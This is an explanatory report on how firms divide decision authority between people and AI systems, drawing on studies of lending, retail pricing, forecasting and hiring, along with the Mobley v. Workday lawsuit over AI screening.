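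People may also misuse an algorithm even when they share the company's goals. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count evidence twice if both they and the AI have seen it. For example, a good reference might double a manager's odds that a supplier is reliable, which raises an even chance to 67%. If the AI's estimate rests on the same reference and she treats it as separate evidence, she will double the odds again and reach 80%. A weak AI whose information partly overlaps with hers may add too little to make up for this mistake, in which case the firm should withhold its estimate. If the AI is sufficiently capable, its estimate is worth showing her despite the double counting.

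### Whether people really work less

The best-known experiment on falling effort dates from 2022. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check every answer. Some recruiters had no AI and the others had one of three AIs, whose accuracy they knew. After 12 practice applications, the results were as follows, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

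| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. But the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* was about 0.5). Recruiters with the 75% AI had a clearer lead on a second measure, which took their confidence into account, but even that was borderline (*p* was 0.05 to 0.06). The time recruiters spent doesn't fit the 2020 model well either. In that model people work hardest with no AI, but these recruiters spent about as long with the 85% AI as with none, and about 50% longer with the 75% AI. They may have used the extra time to check a tool they distrusted.

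Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points if it had decided alone. Even the recruiters with an almost perfect AI got 15% of applications wrong, mostly by overruling it. For a task like this one, the experiment supports giving the AI authority more than it supports making the AI less accurate. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the numbers did.

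The online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is a larger and more recent test. Participants judged statements taken from Wikipedia and could look things up. Showing them the AI's estimate made them use outside sources 9% less often and click a search link 11% less often. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it gave even odds. This supports the claim that AI reduces effort, but the reduced effort did little harm. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's estimate to 72.3% with it, and the researchers found no reason to show people a less informative estimate.

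The best arrangement in the experiment used a referral threshold to divide the final say between people and the AI, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. Letting people see the AI's estimate in the cases referred to them added only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues then used the participants' behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The predicted share of cases best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. Accuracy would be 86.4% if Sol decided every case, 86.7% if people decided that 13.9%, and 83.0% if people saw Sol's estimates and decided every case. For this task, giving people the final say on every case would now reduce accuracy by more than three points.

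Neither experiment tests the model's claim that people work harder when they have the final say, because neither compared people who had it with people whose findings the AI could overrule. The participants also earned more for being accurate and had no favourites of their own. If α and β are both 1, the model gives the same effort and payoff whoever has the final say, so experiments like these are a poor test of that claim. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on technology and work and found that only 14 offered direct evidence on who should hold decision authority.

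### Third parties, fairness and blame

The 2020 model counts only the payoffs of the firm and its employee, so harm to anyone else affects the result only if one of them cares about it. Suppose that in the first example the firm's favourite supplier is cheap because it pollutes a river, which lowers local people's payoff by 0.5, and the manager's favourite does not pollute. Replacing the manager's decision with a perfect AI's raises the firm's payoff from 0.8 to 1, but the combined payoff of the firm and the local people falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An AI that follows the firm's interests more closely than its staff do can therefore harm people who were protected only because the staff wanted something different.

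Fairness enters the model in the same indirect way. Athey and colleagues mention a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. In the model, this is a disagreement with the firm and lowers α. If the firm shares the prejudice, α is 1 and the discrimination does not count as a problem. The model also leaves out who is harmed by errors. A firm that chose an unreliable AI to keep its staff alert might gain on average while its customers suffered mistakes that a better system would have avoided.

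In the model, authority is only the power to choose, and nobody has to answer for the choice. With the payoffs in the first example and an AI of 0.6, the manager should have the final say, and her best effort is 0.7. She will then approve the AI's recommendation without having learned the facts herself in 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6). Her employer may have good reasons for this arrangement and still blame her when one of those suppliers fails. Fear of blame could make her investigate more, but it could also make her follow the AI even when she knows better, since a bad decision may be easier to defend if the software recommended it.

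## Loan officers and retail managers who may overrule an algorithm

Loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, often overrule its AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. The lender had already tried leaving every decision to people and then every decision to AI. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 18,490 of its loans to estimate how much the officers' changes were worth.

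### From people to AI and back

From 2016 to 2020, the company's loan officers decided every case using financial records and what they knew of the borrower. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided alone. The company then brought in new, experienced officers, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers to make up for their risk. Competition was also pushing the company towards small businesses that are harder to judge from data. Chen and colleagues studied only this last arrangement, so they cannot tell whether it earns more than the all-human one did.

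A customer officer helps each applicant with the form. The AI adds more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. It then recommends approval or refusal, along with the amount, interest rate and term that it predicts will be most profitable. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons. Half an hour gives the loan officer time to learn something that isn't in the AI's data, so the officer can have real as well as formal authority over the decision.

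### What the overrides earned

Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a credit limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took CNY 100,000. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have taken CNY 50,000 on the AI's terms. The actual loan earned CNY 5,933, and the hypothetical one would have earned CNY 3,491. The officer therefore added CNY 2,442 in profit, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

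The average profit across all the loans was CNY 13,153 on the officers' terms and CNY 12,109 on the AI's, a gain of 8.6% before the cost of the officers' time. The officers approved credit limits 27% higher than the AI recommended, lent for 25 months instead of 17, and charged less interest. Their changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

The average gain depends heavily on the study's assumptions. In the example, the officer's loan earned 5.9% of the amount borrowed and the AI's would have earned 7.0%, so the officer's loan earned more in total only because it was larger. If the company could have lent the other CNY 50,000 to someone else on the AI's terms, it would have earned CNY 6,982 in total, and the override would have cost it CNY 1,049. Chen and colleagues also assumed that borrowers would have repaid just as reliably on the AI's terms. When the AI had recommended refusal,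 they assumed that the company would lend the money to someone else at its average interest rate, but with the original borrower's repayment record. The estimate therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI spotting a bad risk. The study is better evidence about which overrides do well than about whether people beat the AI on average.

Profit also doesn't measure what happens to borrowers who struggle to repay, so an override can count as successful even if the borrower was pressured into paying. Roughly one loan in six was at least ten days late at some point, yet the company nearly always recovers the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying.

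### Which overrides did well

The table shows how the value of the officers' changes differed between loans with a given feature and loans without it, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The last two columns show the results before and after 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it paid bonuses.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
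| Officer noted family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer noted business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
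| Officer behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval around a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first four features involve soft information. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. On a loan of CNY 100,000, a note about family support was associated with about CNY 460 more profit relative to the AI's terms. When the officer and borrower had the same home province, the profit was about CNY 1,000 lower, probably because officers were lenient with people from home. Officers also seem to have lowered their standards when they fell behind their colleagues, whose progress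 the company displays on a large screen in the meeting room.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. The AI is good at assessing borrowers who have several debts, and the company's system flags these cases for the officers. Chen and colleagues infer that officers who still made costly changes distrusted the AI, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But the officers may have found these loans hard to assess. Requesting a document again could be a sign of care, and its effect was no longer significant once the analysis included all the features. That analysis explained only about 3% of the variation in results, so a company could not use it to predict whether a particular override would be profitable.

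The new bonus gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Until then, the company had not explicitly counted loan quality. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to home ties and remote areas shrank, but the losses linked to other debts, peak hours and falling behind colleagues grew. Officers with more at stake may have relied more on their own judgment, even where the AI's was better. The study had no comparison group, and the company separated its lending department from its sales department at about the same time, which could also have reduced favouritism.

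### The applicants missing from the data

Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping records of the applicants it refuses, so Chen and colleagues saw only approved loans. They argue that this does little harm to their analysis. Officers rarely refuse someone the AI would approve, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer and the AI agreed and there was no override to value.

That is a fair answer if the only question is how much the overrides earned, but the missing cases include every wrongful refusal. The officers might be approving nine in ten of the qualified applicants the AI would turn down, or one in ten. The 61% figure doesn't show which, because it is a share of approved loans, not the share of the AI's refusals that officers reversed. The privacy rule that protects refused applicants' data also prevents anyone from calculating an adverse impact ratio or otherwise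 checking whether the company treated them fairly.

### Showing people the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had evaluators decide on loan applications by themselves, then see an algorithm's recommendation and make a final decision. They gave evaluators either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of either people or the algorithm alone. Showing the reasons increased the benefit of working together when information was rich but reduced it when information was limited, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a research page by Tian Lu, one of the experimenters.

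In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, especially when those reasons were inconsistent, but didn't make them disagree much more often. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper while listing mostly points in her favour. Such overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions, because the algorithm was usually right.

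Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a related experiment with an Asian microloan company. A basic file held 12 facts, such as income and repayment history, and a rich file added 60 more, on matters such as online shopping and phone use. With the rich file, the default rate was 10.6% for people alone, 5.2% for the AI alone and 3.1% for people who saw the AI's recommendations and reasons, according to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025). People improved on the AI only when they had both the rich file and the reasons. But a lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so these figures alone don't show that the decisions were better.

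The AI in that experiment gave heavy weight to spending on online games, which put women at a disadvantage because they play less. Evaluators who saw its reasons reconsidered some cases and reduced the gender gap. However, Lu's page also describes a study of microloans in which human evaluators favoured women, and algorithms trained on their decisions were less biased than the evaluators.

Giving managers reasons for an algorithm's answer may help because people often don't know when they have information the algorithm lacks. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's in the same proportions every time. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 umbrellas, the software predicts 100, and she always picks the midpoint, 150. If she knows about an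 upcoming festival that the software has no data on, 150 is too low. If she is only guessing, it is probably too high. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its answer. A company could give managers a single list of these inputs without explaining every decision.

Some reviewers prefer not to see an algorithm's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when its explanation showed that it had marked down a borrower for being female or non-White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A bonus like the Zhejiang lender's could have the same effect, so displaying the reasons automatically is safer than leaving officers to ask for them.

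### Complicated cases and missing information

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting in a randomised test of car loans. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell sharply on riskier and more complex ones. Part of the gap arose because human underwriters had an incentive to win business by charging too little.

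The car-loan test doesn't contradict the Zhejiang results, since it compared people against software, while the Zhejiang officers could use the AI's recommendation. Both studies are evidence against the common policy of sending complicated cases to people. A borrower with five debts is a complicated case, but the debts are on record, and software can analyse them better than a tired officer. People are more useful when important facts are missing from the record.

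Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found the same pattern when they gave lenders more discretion. They studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies bought credit scores from Credit2B, whose neural network also recommended a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, staff at a random half of the companies got a slider for adjusting the recommended limit to reflect what they knew. Staff at the other companies could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

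The slider changed who got credit but not how much the companies lent in total. Staff made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more at the companies with the slider. The improvement came mostly from customers that were private firms with no social media accounts, about which the software had the least information. The slider made no clear difference for publicly traded firms or for private firms that used social media.

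It made repayment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Total orders also grew by 68% more at the companies with the slider, so staff may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, which the credit score didn't take into account. The data don't show which customers placed the extra orders, and two months is too short to tell whether any added risk was worthwhile.

A person can also be useful without making the decision more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with a large European savings bank that used AI to produce investment advice. Giving a human adviser the final say did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more, especially on risky investments. They trusted it more because a person was involved, not because they thought the adviser had improved it. This helps customers when the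 advice is good, but a bank could use the same trust to sell them bad investments.

Even loan officers' advantage in soft information may not last. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the Zhejiang officers' notes by topic, so a lender could give such notes to its AI as data. The officer would then be useful mainly for getting information from the applicant. Applicants can use AI too. In an experiment described on Lu's page, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, and AI helped write between none and 75% of them. When 15% to 30% of the applications were AI-assisted, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions.

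### Car parts and clothes

A retailer has sales records for thousands of products, so its managers may have less to add than a loan officer who has just met the borrower. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing.

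A later experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92%. These merchants adjusted the sales forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, which then calculated the stock. This suggests that a company should ask its staff what they know and let software do the calculation, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Eight laboratory experiments by Flicker also support this division of work, since a method that turned managers' forecasts into orders did better than either the managers' own orders or the software alone.

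The gains came from a small share of the 17,476 products in Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix. For the 521 growth products, merchants' changes cut the forecast's average squared error by 61%, but for established products they made almost no difference. The 10% of products with the highest margins produced two-thirds of the total profit gain. The top 30% produced 107% of it, because changes to some of the other products lost money. The chain could therefore have earned slightly more by having merchants review only that 30%.

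It also matters whether a manager raises or lowers a forecast. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Manual changes improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when they were large. A company might reasonably require stronger evidence from a manager who wants to raise a sales forecast than from one who wants to lower it.

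Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets managers override prices. Every week, its software sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further. They may know about a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they choose one discount for all countries, while the software adjusts to each market. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country rather than individual prices. Prices set by managers made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

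Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested what happened when Zalando blocked managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm. The first experiment, with 32,000 products in 12 countries, included only overrides that a formula predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking them raised profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profits, because the average combined the effects of good and bad overrides. The overrides predicted to do best raised profits. Blocking those predicted to do worst again seemed to raise profits, but this time the effect could have been due to chance.

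Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only the overrides that are likely to do badly. The formula compares the profit margins the company predicts at the software's price and at the manager's, so software would in effect have a veto over the people who overrule it. A manager who has spotted a trend that the predictions miss could have a good override blocked because it looks like a mistake. The company could guard against this by letting through a random sample of the overrides it would normally block and checking how they do.

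### Rules for overriding

A company can learn from overrides only if it records them. Credit2B's system did not save the slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. The Zhejiang lender's written reasons made it possible to discover that family support was a better sign than a shared home province. The lender requires a reason for every decision, including those that follow the AI. A company that asks for reasons only when staff disagree with the AI makes agreement the easier choice, which encourages automation bias. Being clear about who is deciding also helps. In another microlending experiment, described on Lu's page, reminding evaluators that they were the main authority made them study the information more closely and feel more responsible, without making their decisions worse.

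Limits on overrides should depend on what people are likely to know in each type of case. A retailer could let merchants adjust forecasts for new and high-margin products and leave the rest to software. A lender could give officers more freedom with businesses that have few records and less with borrowers whose many debts are all on file. Some limits are easy to impose. The Zhejiang lender could take down the screen and, because it already assigns cases to officers at random, it could also exclude officers who come from the borrower's home province.

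Using profit to decide which decisions get human review may be unfair to people applying for loans, though it is harmless when the decisions are about brake pads. If a lender saved its officers' time for the largest loans, a market trader who wanted a small one would have no chance to explain a misleading record. To be fair to small borrowers, the lender would need to reserve some reviews for them, even when those reviews cost more than they earn.

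Lu advises lenders to review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. The difficulty is that a lender normally learns about only one of these errors:

| AI recommends | Officer decides | What the lender finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refusal | Approval | Whether the override was a mistake |
| Approval | Refusal | Nothing |
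| Refusal | Refusal | Nothing |

Wrongly overriding a refusal eventually puts a default on a loan officer's record, while wrongly refusing a good borrower does not. The Zhejiang lender's bonus counts defaults directly but reflects a wrongful refusal only as one fewer approved loan. Officers who want to protect their records therefore have a reason to refuse borderline applicants, unless they need more approvals.

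To measure wrongful refusals, a lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends CNY 20,000 for a year to 100 of them. If 70 repay in full with 15% interest and the other 30 repay only half the principal, the lender earns CNY 210,000 in interest and loses CNY 300,000 in principal. For a net loss of CNY 90,000, it learns that probably between 61% and 79% of the people it refuses would have repaid. To compare groups, it would need a sample of about 100 from each. These applicants would become borrowers, so the Zhejiang lender could keep their records. But the 30 who failed to repay might be worse off for having taken part, so the lender should keep the loans small and not send collectors to their relatives.

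## Job interviews run by AI and hiring decided by people

The loan officers in Zhejiang both questioned the applicant and made the decision. In 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions tried separating these tasks by having an AI conduct phone interviews with applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, while its recruiters made every hiring decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment testing this arrangement with about 70,000 applications.

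### The voice-interview experiment

Of the 67,056 eligible applications, the firm assigned 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to human interviewers, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two. The AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants interviewed by the AI learned at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Everyone who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

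| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there after a month. About 82% of those who started in each group were still there a month later, so the whole gain in retention came from more people starting work. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that only some of the hires had performance records.

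One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI collected more information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human interviewers also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, while the AI ended about 7% early for that reason. An interviewer who can end the conversation makes part of the hiring decision, so using the AI moved some authority from the interview to the later review.

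In the experiment, recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, while a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant judged each AI interview. Some of the effect could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview, which a company could do without AI. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They gave those interviews slightly higher scores, but relied on the scores less and on the language test more when deciding whom to hire.

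### The cost of reviewing

The AI could call at any hour, so interviews happened sooner. But among phone applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. The whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). These figures measure waiting time, not the minutes recruiters spent on each review. Recruiters already know what an applicant said if they conducted the interview themselves, but after an AI interview they have to listen to the recording or read the transcript. Delay matters in this business because good applicants often apply to several firms at once.

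Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. At the lowest price the firm saves $1.18 per interview, and at the highest it loses $0.55. The estimate leaves out any extra reviewing time. If that time costs half as much as a human interview, or $1.24, even the cheapest AI saves nothing on interviews. The case for using AI would then depend on the additional hires. In countries where a human interview costs $6.37, the potential savings are much larger.

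The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder for them to report only the favourable results. PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### What applicants chose, and what went wrong

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them straight away. The AI also called applicants who did not respond to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. These calls may have raised the share who picked it. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, but found the AI's less natural.

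Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, so an employer could treat the choice itself as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on this experiment, in which firms that do so make better hires but leave weaker applicants worse off than if they had assigned interviewers at random. A company that offers a human interviewer as a courtesy or a protection should hide the applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. PSG's recruiters could not see the choice for phone applicants, but they knew it for those who came in person.

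The AI had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with it. The gains in the first table already include these cases, because the comparison covers everyone assigned to the AI. Although applicants do better on average, people with a stammer or an unfamiliar accent could lose their chance of a job if the speech recognition fails more often for them. A company should compare failure rates between groups and offer a prompt human interview to anyone whose speech the system cannot recognize.

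### What the experiment shows about fairness

In a survey after the interview, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian takes this as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other systems. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but only 62 and 22 people, respectively, reported discrimination, and 14% of those invited completed the survey.

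The survey also measures how applicants felt about the interview, so it can only capture discrimination they notice. A woman could report being asked whether she plans to have children, but not that a recruiter later gave her transcript a lower score than a man's. To detect such bias, the researchers would need to compare the offer rates of men and women with similar qualifications under each kind of interviewer. The main results pool all applicants, so they don't show who received the extra offers. The firm also cannot tell how the people it rejected would have performed.

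Recruiters made the final decision in all three groups, so the experiment also cannot show whether their involvement made hiring fairer. That would require comparing their decisions with an AI's, or seeing what they do when an AI gives them biased advice.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment at the University of Washington in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Names and memberships in student or cultural groups indicated the candidates' race. The researchers had matched the competing work histories for quality.

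Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. In other rounds, the researchers simulated a biased AI. They modelled its moderate bias on real language models. For high-status jobs with White and Black candidates, for example, it favoured the White candidates about 84% of the time. Participants closely followed the biased recommendations, choosing the favoured group up to 90% of the time. They did so even when the AI's preferences contradicted common stereotypes, so the result doesn't simply reflect their existing prejudices.

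The trade publication HR Dive quoted Wilson as saying that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But even when the bias was obvious, with the AI recommending candidates of only one race for a job, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

A reviewer is unlikely to notice a moderate bias from one shortlist. If both recommended candidates are White, they could easily be the two best. The pattern becomes clear only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, so a company needs audits of the whole system as well as people who approve individual cases.

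The experiment is less informative about what people do when the AI recommends a clearly worse candidate. The CVs were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little else to base their choice on. The candidates were also fictional. Still, many real hiring decisions are close, and an AI that sways every close decision the same way can exclude many people.

Training may help a little. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with ideas such as high status, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that she did not want to put all the responsibility on the people using AI, because its developers know the risks too.

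### Managers who overrule a useful test

Managers can also make hiring worse by overruling good advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could overrule it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. However, managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had workers who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on good information that the test didn't capture, their exceptions should have done at least as well as the test's choices. How long someone stays is only one sign of a good hire, and the test was much simpler than today's AI, but the result fits the evidence on retail managers whose overrides reduced profits.

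The managers and the University of Washington participants made opposite mistakes, and a right to overrule the software prevents neither kind. In a field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not, so it isn't safe to assume that people are less biased than the AI.

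Human review may still matter to applicants. Zhao and Wei describe two studies in which people reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. The studies didn't establish that the reviewed decisions were fairer. An employer could gain goodwill from a review even if it didn't change the decision, just as the bank customers trusted advice more because a human adviser was involved.

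### How a filter decides before people do

Recruiters can only choose among the applicants they see. Even at PSG, software scored phone applicants on how much detail they gave when they first expressed interest, and those who scored below a threshold never got an interview. At an employer with a stricter filter, this screening can matter more than all the later stages.

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply for a job. An AI filter passes 40% of the younger group and 24% of the older one. Recruiters don't know about this difference, and they hire one in ten of the candidates they see from each group.

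| Stage | Under 40 | 40 or over | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the AI filter | 400 (40%) | 240 (24%) | 0.6 |
| Hired, as a share of those recruiters saw | 40 (10%) | 24 (10%) | 1 |
| Hired, as a share of everyone who applied | 40 (4%) | 24 (2.4%) | 0.6 |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.6 after the filter and still 0.6 at the end. An audit of the recruiters alone would find a perfect ratio of 1. The reason is that the ratios multiply:

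overall ratio = filter's ratio × recruiters' ratio.

If the recruiters' ratio is 1, the overall ratio equals the filter's. To raise the overall ratio to 0.8, the usual warning level, recruiters would have to hire 13.3% of the older candidates they see and 10% of the younger ones, which means 32 older hires instead of 24. They could make this correction deliberately only if they knew about the filter's effect. If the groups differed by race instead of age, US law would usually forbid recruiters to apply an easier standard to one group.

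Because the ratios multiply, two stages that each look acceptable can produce a poor result together. If the filter and the recruiters both have a ratio of 0.8 against the same group, the overall ratio is 0.64.

Recruiters can treat candidates alike by applying the same standard to everyone rather than by hiring the same proportion of each group. If the filter applies a higher standard to older applicants, those who pass may be better on average, and recruiters who judge everyone by the same standard will hire a larger share of them. This can offset part of the harm. But if the filter passes 90 of 100 well-qualified younger applicants and 54 of 100 well-qualified older ones, recruiters who recognise every good candidate will still hire only 90 and 54, because they never see the other 46 older applicants.

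Under US law, an employer can be liable for an unfair screening stage even if the final stage is fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written promotion test at 68% of the rate of White employees. The employer then promoted enough of the Black employees who passed to give Black employees a higher overall promotion rate than White employees. The Supreme Court ruled that Black employees who failed the test could still sue, because the law protects each person's chance to compete as well as the group's final numbers.

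An employer can check its AI filter before anyone is hired by comparing pass rates between groups. It can also send recruiters a random sample of rejected applications, mixed in with accepted ones and without the AI's scores. If recruiters want to interview many of the rejected applicants, the filter is probably rejecting people it should pass. Recruiters can't find these errors by reviewing only the accepted candidates.

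### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit about AI hiring software concerns this early stage. Derek Mobley, whom the law firm Fisher Phillips describes as a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its software blocked more than 100 of his applications before employers considered them (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). According to the complaint, one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

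Mobley's claims rely on California law and on federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). An important part of the case is disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. An employer can usually defend such a practice by showing a good job-related reason for it.

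Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so he first had to show that these laws could apply to it. They cover employers, employment agencies and, in some circumstances, an employer's agents. An agent here means someone to whom the employer has delegated part of its work, not an AI agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, but that Mobley had plausibly alleged it was an agent. Employers have traditionally decided which applicants to reject and which to consider further. If they hand that task to Workday's software, the judge reasoned, Workday may be liable much as a human recruiter working for them would be. She distinguished this from using a spreadsheet that only applies the employer's own rule.

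On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true, as the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Judge Lin therefore ruled on a question of law and did not find that the software had rejected Mobley or discriminated against anyone.

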